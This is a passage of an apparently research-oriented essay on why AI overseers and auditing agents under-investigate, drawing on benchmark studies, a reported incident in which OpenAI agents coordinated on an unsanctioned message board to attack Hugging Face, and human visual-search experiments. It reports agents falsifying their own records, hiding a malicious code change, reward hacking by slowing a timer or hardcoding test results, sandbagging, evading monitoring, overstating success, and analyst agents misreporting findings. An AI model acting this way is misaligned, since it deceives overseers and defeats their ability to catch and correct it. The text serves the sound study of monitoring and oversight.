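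In 175 cases, the agent was supposed to take no action, but only after finding out why none was needed. The ten combinations of model and supporting software stopped before completing the required investigation in 21.7 to 62.9 per cent of attempts. An agent that stops early can still leave the account in the correct state, so a reward based only on the outcome would count the attempt as a success.

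An overseer that judges supplied facts well may still investigate poorly. On one set of cases, three of the combinations judged a proposed action correctly at least 95 per cent of the time when they only had to assess it, but succeeded at most 52 per cent of the time when they had to gather the evidence and act on it. A principal who tests an overseer only on complete case files could therefore greatly overestimate how well it will do when it has to find the evidence itself.

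### Answers without any search

Sometimes agents do not search at all. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave agents ten tools for searching medical papers, trials and databases, and asked them questions that researchers have not yet settled. On a set of 525 research priorities, GLM-5.1 made no tool call in 65 per cent of its answers, DeepSeek-V4 in 62 per cent and Qwen3.6 in 22 per cent. In many of these answers, the agent declined to attempt the question.

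It is less clear that GLM-5.1 was wrong to abandon its tools. On the 657 hardest questions, it passed the benchmark's checklist 26.6 per cent of the time with tools and 30.8 per cent without them. GPT-5.5, which kept using its tools, also did about equally well with and without them. If searching does not improve the answer, skipping it may be the best response to the reward. However, the checklist measures how well an answer covers known facts and uncertainties, many of which a model may remember from training. An overseer cannot know from training what is in a file that an agent changed an hour ago.

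In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) asked a research agent to improve a model that predicts where vegetation burns. The agent did investigate, but it tended to stop early, accepting the first mechanism that looked defensible and writing its report after one shallow pass. When they added a paragraph to the prompt encouraging it to consider mechanisms from other fields, it started in a different place but stopped just as soon.

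A separate program then reviewed the evidence whenever the agent was ready to stop, and reopened the search if necessary. In one run, the program made the agent try combinations it had not considered, and the agent kept its original model. These runs show that outside review can extend a search, but there are too few of them to show how often this improves the result.

### Asking for the verdict before and after each call

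An agent may make many tool calls without using what they return. One way to detect this is to ask for its answer immediately before and after each call. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with an agent that answered multiple-choice questions about images using tools such as text recognition and object detection. At each point, they required it to choose one option based on the evidence so far. They kept these forced answers out of the agent's own work.

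Of 15,782 calls, 11.8 per cent changed a wrong answer into a right one, 9.9 per cent changed a right answer into a wrong one, and 78.3 per cent left the answer unchanged. Liu and colleagues then trained a small program to block calls that seemed unlikely to help. It reduced the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02 and raised accuracy from 70.8 to 72.5 per cent. Asking the agent to judge whether each call was worthwhile had the opposite effect, with more than twice as many calls and accuracy of 60 per cent.

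Most of the unchanged answers may still have followed useful searches, because a plan can be worth following even when few of its checks change the verdict. The two-check plan in the example with rare violations is worth following, and it takes 1,065 checks per thousand cases. Only a second positive changes which verdict is more likely, and that happens in about 15 cases, so almost 99 per cent of the checks would leave the overseer's forced verdict unchanged.

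A monitor that had learned to skip such calls would never start investigating. Asking for a probability instead of a verdict would avoid much of this problem, since the first positive result raises the reported probability from 2 to 24.6 per cent. An experimenter could also let the overseer reply that it does not yet have enough evidence. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) allows such a reply, "no candidate", when requesting an interim answer. It also reports that agents react differently when forced to answer partway through, so the experimenter should request the answer on a copy of the conversation and discard the reply.

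### Removing or reversing the evidence

A more direct test is to keep the tool call and remove its result. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* applied this test to two agents that write code to examine images. In the paper's opening example, an agent asked what a glove is made of runs code that only loads and displays the image it already has. To test how much the agents relied on such calls, the researchers replaced the results with a blank. In another version, they kept the results but removed the calls that produced them.

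On questions about real-world images, the blanked version of DeepEyesV2 and the normal agent were both right or both wrong 90.0 per cent of the time. The version with results but no calls agreed with the normal agent 82.8 per cent of the time, about the same as an agent with no tools (82.9 per cent). Writing a call therefore affected which questions DeepEyesV2 got right more than seeing the result did. The other agent, Thyme, did not show this pattern, as both versions agreed with the normal agent about 99 per cent of the time.

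Removing a result doesn't show whether the agent would have responded to contrary evidence. A call should therefore count as *search for show* only if the verdict would have been the same whatever the call had returned, and the call led to no later step that could have changed the verdict.

To apply the definition, an experimenter has to write convincing evidence for the opposite verdict. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) uses a model to name a plausible alternative to the correct answer, such as another city or year. The same model, given a separate prompt, then answers the question from each version of the passages alone, to test whether the altered version supports the alternative.

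*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) applies a similar test to legal reasoning. It keeps the facts of a case fixed, changes the law the model must apply, and checks whether the verdict changes. Two different laws can lead to the same outcome, so an unchanged verdict is evidence of a problem only when the correct verdicts differ. Similarly, an overseer's verdict should not change if the disabled test is renamed, but it should change if the file is replaced with one in which the test is active, provided nothing else in the case justifies a flag.

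Lin and colleagues tested how agents act when decisive evidence is missing or contrary. In 43 cases that called for one action, such as issuing a refund, they made one decisive record unavailable. Three agents became 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but still acted in about half of the cases. In 65 of the 66 attempts that ended in action, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the record, so someone who saw only the list of calls would have thought the agent had checked it.

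In 22 of the cases, the researchers also changed a record so that it ruled the action out, which reduced the probability of acting by 55 to 70 percentage points. The agents' actions therefore depended heavily on the evidence, and contrary evidence reduced the probability of acting more than missing evidence did. When the researchers added irrelevant records to the cases with missing evidence, the agents made about one more call per attempt but showed no clear change in how often they acted.

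An overseer can also trust a tool's result too readily. Liu and colleagues showed a model images of objects it could see, then inserted a false report that the detector had found nothing. When asked whether the object was visible, the model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.14, compared with 0.99 after a true report. Telling it to distrust reports that contradicted the image raised the average only to 0.46. Such a model would pass a test of whether its verdict changes when the evidence is reversed, but an agent under review could mislead it with a forged log. A good overseer should let a tool's output change its verdict only when that output is reliable.

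### Separating search for show from other failures

An overseer may also reach a wrong verdict after several tool calls because it was unlucky in its search, didn't open the decisive file, or misread what it found. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, separated several of these causes by intervening at different points. They gave agents difficult questions that the same models had answered wrongly from memory, and let them search a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They sometimes reminded the agents of the wrong answer.

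Without help, the page containing the answer appeared in the search results in only 31 to 44 per cent of attempts. When the researchers placed it at the top of the first results, the agents still opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46 per cent of attempts, so better search results alone would not have solved the problem. Putting the decisive passage directly into the agent's instructions raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 points for Nemotron, compared with supplying an irrelevant passage. Nemotron gained less partly because, in 19 of 51 attempts, it kept searching until it reached its limit and gave no answer, even though it had received the decisive passage at the start.

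A separate experiment without search tools tested whether models would abandon a wrong first guess. When the supplied text contained the answer, three of the four models were almost as accurate after a confident statement of the wrong answer as without one. Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16 points after such a statement, and by 33 points when a user insisted on the wrong answer. With the same user pressure, gpt-oss lost 13 points, but it declined to answer more often than it repeated the error. An overseer would face equivalent pressure from a confident closing report.

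Misreading evidence and ignoring it require different tests. Li and colleagues report 23 attempts in which the shopping agent found the best product but rejected it because it misread, forgot or misjudged a fact, usually the price. These attempts came from 19 combinations of model, task and shop, and in 13 of those combinations the same model succeeded in another attempt when it handled the fact correctly. The agent's conclusion did depend on what it believed it had found, so it was not searching just to appear thorough.

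The following changes would help to distinguish these causes in a monitor that clears the payment program despite its disabled test.

| Possible cause | Change to the case | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky search | List the test file first | The monitor opens it and flags the case |
| File left unopened | Put the file's contents in the monitor's instructions | It flags the case, though listing the file first had no effect |
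| Misread evidence | Ask a copy of the monitor what the file shows | It fails to report that the test is disabled |
| Search for show | Supply the file, then ask a copy what it shows | The copy reports the disabled test, but the monitor still clears the case |
| Failure to finish | Supply the file at the start | The monitor keeps searching and gives no verdict |

When the monitor correctly clears a clean program, the experimenter can disable a test and have the monitor repeat its check. If the monitor flags the program, its original check had confirmed a correct first guess. If it still clears the program even though it can report what the file shows, the check did not affect its verdict.

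### Which tests would work on an overseer

Of these experiments, only the fact-checking trial studied overseers, but several of the methods would work on overseers with little change. A trainer who can copy and continue an overseer's conversations could ask it for interim verdicts and blank out its tool results. Neither test requires knowing the right verdict. When violations are rare, an interim verdict of "clear" reveals little, so it would be better to ask for a probability. The trainer should also repeat some cases unchanged, because a model can give different verdicts on the same evidence.

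The failed-source experiment is also easy to adapt for overseers. The trainer needs software that can return irrelevant results, a question about whether each result was useful, and enough cases to compare different histories at the same step. The same software can run the enforced rule, but for an overseer the rule should end in a referral instead of a forced verdict.

Reversing or withholding evidence takes more preparation, because the trainer has to know which record decides the case. Trainers know this when they plant the violation themselves. A trainer could make two copies of each program, one with the test disabled and one with it active, and give both the same closing report. The rest of the record has to match each version, or the monitor may find the change in the file history or by rerunning the tests. A monitor that relies only on the report would give both copies the same verdict,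 apart from random variation. This comparison works even if violations are rare in ordinary use, because the trainer chooses the cases.

SafeActBench's program for checking evidence would need a new list of required facts for each kind of case. Writing this list is practical for routine reviews, where the monitor should always confirm that the test files are unchanged and the tests pass, but much harder for open-ended investigations, where nobody knows beforehand which facts will matter. *CAVEAT*'s shops would not work here unchanged, but a trainer could copy their design by changing the order of files or the prominence of the closing report while keeping the facts the same.

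## AI investigators in audits and in a real incident

Experimenters can learn what an overseer responds to by changing one detail at a time. In a real audit, the overseer gets a broad question and a lot of material, and must decide for itself what to examine. Researchers have observed AI investigators doing this in audits of models in which the researchers had planted faults, and after a security incident whose full extent nobody knew.

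### Looking for planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. All of them then had either weaker or stronger training to stop them from confessing.

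The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers prompted to find the behaviour. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had another tool. The researchers kept prompting it to continue until it had written 25,000 tokens, then asked for ten guesses. Another model decided whether any of the ten was right. With 16 attempts at each of the 56 models, each overall success rate is based on 896 attempts.

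This setup is easier than ordinary oversight in some ways. Every model had something to find, so the investigator had no incentive to answer "clear", and only one of its ten guesses had to be right. It also couldn't end the search early, although 25,000 tokens may have been too few to find some behaviours.

Three of the tools changed how the investigator could question the model. With text completion, the investigator gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. With prefilling, it writes the first words of the model's answer, and with user sampling, it has the model write the user's next message. Each may reveal something the model hides when answering as an assistant. Each tool also had a version with a helper, a second model that writes many varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results.

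| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prefilling or user sampling, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Records of earlier automated audits | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools helped mostly on models trained on documents. When those models had the weaker training against confessing, an investigator using text completion with a helper found the behaviour in 86.6 per cent of attempts. On models trained on conversations, with the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered it. A principal who tested an investigator only on the easier models would greatly overestimate how well it would do on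 the harder ones.

### What a tool can reveal and what the agent finds

Text completion was the most useful tool with a helper but made no difference without one. One reason is that the agent never used it in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. The helper version reliably revealed some document-trained behaviours, but Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent working without a helper found these in only about 15 per cent of runs.

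Failure to call the tool probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the agent used text completion in a third of those runs, and every success came from that third, it would still have found the behaviour in only 45 per cent of the runs where it used the tool. (The true share may differ, because the two-thirds figure covers all the behaviours.) The agent must also have chosen poor inputs or misread the results. With prefilling, for instance, it often made the model begin with words that the model would probably have used anyway.

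Additional evidence sometimes drew the agent away from a better search. With records of earlier audits by Petri, an automated tool that tests a model in many invented situations, the agent identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Steering a model towards honesty hurt the agent's investigation more, because the steered model often admitted to faults it didn't have and the agent pursued them.

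In other runs, agents had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Petri's summaries of one model clearly described enthusiasm that grew during a conversation, but agents mistook this for sycophancy. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool that reads a model's internal activity pointed to programming contest formats, yet agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. With a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the same tool raised success from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16.

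Anthropic had a similar experience in 2026 when it tested its pre-release audit on three models it had made into saboteurs. The automated auditing agent, working alone, exposed one. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. The scores helped the person find useful evidence, but the agent had not drawn the right conclusion from it.

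### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test began communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the outside inquiry that followed. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million message board entries.

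Three people could not read this much, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed many other agents. OpenAI provided the model credits for free. The work used roughly $400,000 of them, or about $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went to analysing the message board.

The investigators mainly used sweeps, running twelve over the full set of transcripts. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in sections, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, followed up some of them in the transcripts, and wrote a report.

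An early sweep for deception missed agents that had falsified parts of their own records. The investigators found some examples in follow-up work and added a sweep for falsification, which led to 96 transcripts with clear evidence of it. The new sweep still missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. METR thinks the main reason is that the falsification was often too complex for GPT-5.6 Sol to follow.

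Other errors are harder to excuse. An agent preparing a figure left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also asked an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting, and many of its claims did not hold up when checked.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was investigating. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private code repository under a harmless description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. Both analysis agents had the relevant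 evidence, so a longer search would not have helped, and a second opinion from the same model did not help either.

The analysts did better when a task had a definite answer. To test whether their transcripts were complete, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and told an agent to search exhaustively for the action that produced each one, trying new methods if the first failed. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely author of six more. An earlier search of a smaller set of transcripts had traced only three of 15 messages about the attack to their authors. OpenAI searched the same transcripts in more detail and traced six, so the first search had missed at least half of the messages that could be traced. This is the clearest sign of under-investigation in the inquiry, though OpenAI may have used a better method as well as more effort.

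More investigation by the agents also created more work for people. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps. A principal in that position can't easily tell a careful report from a careless one. METR acknowledges that its team had to defer substantially to the agents.

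METR found that better prompts helped somewhat. It believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people could not have done the work in the time available. METR noticed no deliberate deception by the analysts but cannot rule it out. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### False alarms when violations are rare

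Nobody knows everything that happened in the Hugging Face incident, so the investigators could not calculate what share of the misconduct their analysts missed. Measuring that share requires transcripts whose correct labels are known. METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. It includes 103 natural examples of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task. Most of its examples of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, come from a model that the researchers had instructed to sandbag. They then had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the first model's reasoning.

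The monitors in this test read a transcript in parts and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. They made no tool calls, so the test measured how well they judged the evidence they were given. METR compared them at a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of clean transcripts, because that was about as many false alarms as its staff could review. The best monitors caught 87 per cent of reward hacking and 78 per cent of sandbagging.

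Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with two of the original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. At the same false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have persuaded them, but stayed close to the original wording to keep the results comparable.

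Sandbagging detection hardly improved in a year, perhaps because some of the evidence is not in the transcript. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from the monitors, the monitors got worse at detecting sandbagging but stayed about as good at detecting reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the agent's code. To catch an agent that simply performs like a weaker one, an overseer might have to compare the agent's results across many tasks.

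In other misses, the monitor had the evidence it needed. In one transcript, an agent slowed the clock that timed its program, which made the program look faster. The monitor, o4-mini, could see the code but gave a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent can produce more false flags than correct ones, because it applies to clean cases, which vastly outnumber violations in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. About 2 per cent contained severe attempts to evade monitoring, and about 2 per cent contained severe overstatements of success. For either behaviour, that means about 172 violations and 8,428 clean sessions. If an auditor caught 80 per cent of the violations and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of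 the clean sessions, like a single check in the example with rare violations, three out of four of its flags would again be wrong (421 of 559).

The table shows what the same auditor would do with 10,000 cases at different base rates.

| Base rate | Violations flagged | Clean cases flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
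| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

Even if the auditor caught every violation, 71 per cent of its flags would still be false alarms at a base rate of 2 per cent. If it caught 80 per cent of violations, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 to about 1.6 per cent for half of its flags to be right. The auditor could reach that rate by investigating its flags before passing them on, if it had tools that provided new evidence.

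Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are unsuitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The second conclusion needs a qualification when misconduct is rare. If an auditor catches a share d of violations and flags a share f of clean cases, and flags a share q of all cases, the base rate is

p = (q − f) / (d − f).

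With a detection rate d of 0.80, a false-alarm rate f of 0.05 and a true base rate of 2 per cent, the share flagged, q, is 0.065, and the formula correctly returns 0.02. But if the false-alarm rate in use is really 6 per cent and the formula still uses 5 per cent, the estimate rises to 3.3 per cent. If the real rate is 4 per cent, the estimate falls to 0.7 per cent. Even a sample as large as the 1,014 transcripts that METR's reviewers confirmed were clean leaves a margin of error of about 1.3 points in a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It would be safer for people to check a sample of the flags, estimate how many of all the flags are right, and divide that number by d.

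### Skill, prompting and incentives

These investigations contain plenty of shallow or misdirected work, but they do not show that rewarding verdicts caused it. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI trained these models on verdicts alone, and the researchers prompted them without further training. In *MALT*, METR rather than the monitors set the threshold, based on how many false alarms its staff could review.

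Lack of skill could explain many of the failures, and skill is changing quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well AI models find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. In January 2025 the best models found about 30 per cent of errors, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 per cent. Yet a few weeks later, METR's AI analysts, running on a model of the same generation, were losing data and inventing differences. Finding errors in a single paper is a narrower task than deciding what matters in a thousand transcripts, so high scores on the first task are weak evidence of skill at the second.

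Prompting explains some of the rest, since METR got better results by changing its instructions. *AuditBench* suggests that the way the researchers set up the tools also mattered. With the same model as investigator, success rose from about 35 to 58 per cent when a helper chose the inputs for text completion. Choosing inputs was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the result doesn't show whether the agent was unable to choose good inputs or did not try.

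An agent's skill with a tool also affects its incentive to use it. Text completion without a helper did not raise the agent's success rate, so rewarding the agent only for its verdicts would have given it little reason to use this tool, as with Mini-o3 and its zoom.

Separating these causes would take records that neither inquiry was designed to produce. An important one is the investigator's training history, including the reward for a verdict, any penalty for length or tool calls, the step limit, the base rate and the source of the labels. Saved copies of the model from different points in training would be even more useful. A researcher could run each copy on the same *AuditBench* models, once with free choice of tools and once with the text completion tool required. If later copies chose the tool less often but did just as well as earlier ones when they had to use it, the reward would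 be the likely cause, because the model would have kept the skill. If requiring the tool never helped, the reward would not be the main problem.

The researcher could test the effect of prompting separately by telling the investigator to try at least twenty varied inputs with text completion before guessing. If success rose to nearly 58 per cent, the agent had the skill and the original prompt had not led the agent to use it. If the agent followed the instruction and still failed, the researcher could give it the helper's results. If it then succeeded, that would show it could interpret the evidence but not produce it.

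A useful log for an investigation like METR's would record what each analysis agent opened, which parts of the output reached it, and how much of its budget was left when it stopped. Investigators could then tell whether the agent that left out data had never opened the relevant files or had opened them and lost track. They would also need to estimate what the sweeps missed, and could do so by reading some transcripts chosen without regard to the agents' ratings. Falsified records appeared in about 7 per cent of transcripts, so a random hundred would contain only about seven such transcripts, too few for a precise estimate. Planting known cases among the real transcripts would give a better estimate without anyone having to read millions of tokens.

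## Experiments with human inspectors

It is hard to tell from an AI investigator's record whether it searched badly because of its incentives, its prompt or a lack of skill. Psychologists have isolated one such incentive in people by asking them to look for the same kind of target at different base rates and timing how long they look before answering. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

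### Missing rare targets

The best-known demonstration that people miss more targets when targets are rare is Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked at pictures somewhat like X-ray images of luggage and said whether each contained a target. According to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), they missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. The volunteers could look as long as they wanted, but they answered faster just before a miss than just before a success. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner suggested that after many correct "absent" answers, people start to give up in less time than it takes on average to find a target.

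An inspector who only wants to be right as often as possible and an overseer rewarded for accuracy have the same reason to search less. An airport does not want its inspectors to search less, because it loses far more from a missed bomb than from an unnecessary bag search.

### Why people miss them

People might miss rare targets because they stop looking sooner, want stronger evidence before they report a target, or press the usual "absent" key too hastily. We would learn little about AI overseers from mistaken keypresses, so it matters how many of the misses they explain.

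Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults look for a tool among up to 18 objects. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Nearly all the corrections fixed a miss, so people had often seen the tool but answered too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that rarity has no effect once people can correct themselves, but they had too little data to show this. Each group had ten people, who saw only 20 tools each at the lowest base rate, and the miss rate still rose from 4 to 10 per cent as tools became rarer.

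*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) tested whether people miss targets only because they rush the usual answer. If so, they should also rush to answer "present" when nearly every picture contains a target. With targets in 98 per cent of pictures, people raised more false alarms but did not answer "present" any faster, according to the abstract that Schneier reprinted in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010). Wolfe and Van Wert conclude that prevalence affects both how much evidence people need before they call an item a target and how long they look before giving up. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports the second effect, reporting that people look at fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer.

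*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's standard for reporting one was 1.8 standard deviations stricter, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The true shift in the standard is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

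In this kind of analysis, what looks like a stricter standard for reporting a target may still be partly due to early stopping. Someone who inspects only half the objects will miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms, as will someone who applies a stricter standard. A trainer who saw only an overseer's verdicts would have the same difficulty telling the two apart, and would need to see its tool calls as well.

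Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies that told people after every picture whether they were right. They attribute this to people learning how rare targets are when their "absent" answers are constantly confirmed. An outcome reward also grades every verdict, so it resembles the condition with the larger shift. The studies being compared may differ in other ways, but some individual experiments found the same pattern. In one, people missed road hazards more often when hazards were rare, but only if they received feedback.

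### Radiologists and airport screeners

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening workload over nine months, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. The hospital's radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, knowing it was a study, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers on average. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six, and each of the other eight by at least one.

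The two settings differed in more than the base rate, and 15 misses are too few for a precise estimate. Evans and colleagues argue that low motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses in the clinic, because motivation should have been higher there, where the patients seemed real.

Newly trained airport screeners showed a similar effect. In a study described in Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, they examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many banned objects. They got better at detecting the objects in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where banned objects were rare again.

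Not every study finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that rarity did not increase misses, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, however, expertise did not reliably change the size of the effect.

People can also miss a rare kind of target when targets in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92 per cent of those that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. An overseer that often sees disabled tests might similarly miss a rarer form of sabotage.

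### Attempts to reduce the effect

Many attempts to reduce the effect have failed, and Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of a picture they had not looked at, but this did not make their searches more thorough. Neither making people wait before they answered nor showing the objects in two batches eliminated the effect. Filming people made them more accurate at every base rate but did not shrink the gap between base rates. Having a second person search gave mixed results.

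One change to the instructions did eliminate the effect. Researchers told people to always pick the object most like the target, even if no target was present. When a target was present, people often picked it. But when other researchers added a second step, asking people whether the chosen object was a target, the effect returned. This suggests that people sometimes find a rare target and then decide not to report it.

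Planting extra targets has worked better. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 pictures, a tenth of which contained one. Adding 50 pictures with feedback, at least half of which contained a T, helped the students find more of the Ts in the original 250. They also looked for 2.99 seconds before answering "absent", instead of 2.76. Scattering the extra pictures worked about as well as showing them in one burst. False alarms stayed rare, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of targets had increased them in an earlier study.

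When students looked for both T and O, planted targets mostly helped them find whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking showed that the students looked more at objects resembling that letter but did not inspect more objects overall. If this applied to an overseer, planting disabled tests would help it find other disabled tests but might not help it find falsified logs. Planting may also be no better than other safeguards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

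Changing the payoffs helps somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards made people better at detecting rare targets, but prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward. This partly supports contract theory's advice to reward the rarer verdict more. Researchers have also reduced the prevalence effect by falsely telling people that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses. A trainer could make an overseer more willing to flag without corrupting the labels by penalising real misses more heavily.

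### Planted threats at airports

Many airports already plant targets during ordinary work, using software that projects stored images of weapons or bombs onto X-ray images of real luggage. The software notifies screeners when they have found a planted image and records how many they find. Screeners who find too few may have to retrain.

These images need to look real, but many do not. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport. After a correction for how the images were sampled, 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe or lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for those projected onto bags.

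Screeners at the airport found 88 per cent of planted threats, but that figure may overstate how well they find realistic ones. If they found every unrealistic image because it looked odd, they found only about 82 per cent of the realistic ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might start to look for flaws in the images instead of weapons. By contrast, no radiologist in the hospital study reported recognising a planted case. Those cases were real mammograms with invented names, and half were healthy.

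### Laboratory tests of rational inattention

The experiments on rare targets mostly vary the base rate. *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) also varied the rewards and compared people's choices with the attention-cost model. Volunteers saw 100 red and blue balls and usually had to say which of two numbers, such as 49 or 51, was the number of red balls. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time.

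People investigated more when they had more reason to. In one experiment, they could take a safe payment or bet on the number of red balls. Adding a third option, which paid well if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51, made counting more worthwhile. When there were 51, the share of choices for the original bet rose from 28 to 56 per cent, which would not have happened if people had always gathered the same information. Matějka and McKay had predicted that a new option could make an old one more popular.

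Higher rewards also increased accuracy, but not by much. A right answer earned points that raised the chance of winning $40. Accuracy rose from 67 per cent when an answer was worth 5 points to 75 per cent when it was worth 95. If the effort of attention were proportional to mutual information, the log-odds of a right answer would rise in proportion to the reward. Accuracy of 71 per cent at 40 points would then imply 89 per cent at 95 points. Combining people who find attention more or less effortful could explain some of this shortfall, but the shortfall also appears in individual results. Of 221 comparisons between two rewards for the same person, 66 showed a significantly smaller response than predicted and eight a significantly larger one.

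The more general theory fit the data better. Behaviour must meet two conditions for some cost of attention to explain it, and about 81 per cent of people did not significantly violate either. Dean and Neligh also reject the idea that attention has a fixed limit, because people learned more when the reward was higher.

Another experiment raised the probability of one count from 50 to 85 per cent. The model predicted that some people would stop looking and always give the likelier answer. Only 27 to 35 per cent of those people did, compared with 0 to 13 per cent of the people predicted to keep looking. People also made more mistakes when the number of red balls was close to 50, whereas the model predicted that similar counts would be no harder to tell apart than very different ones.

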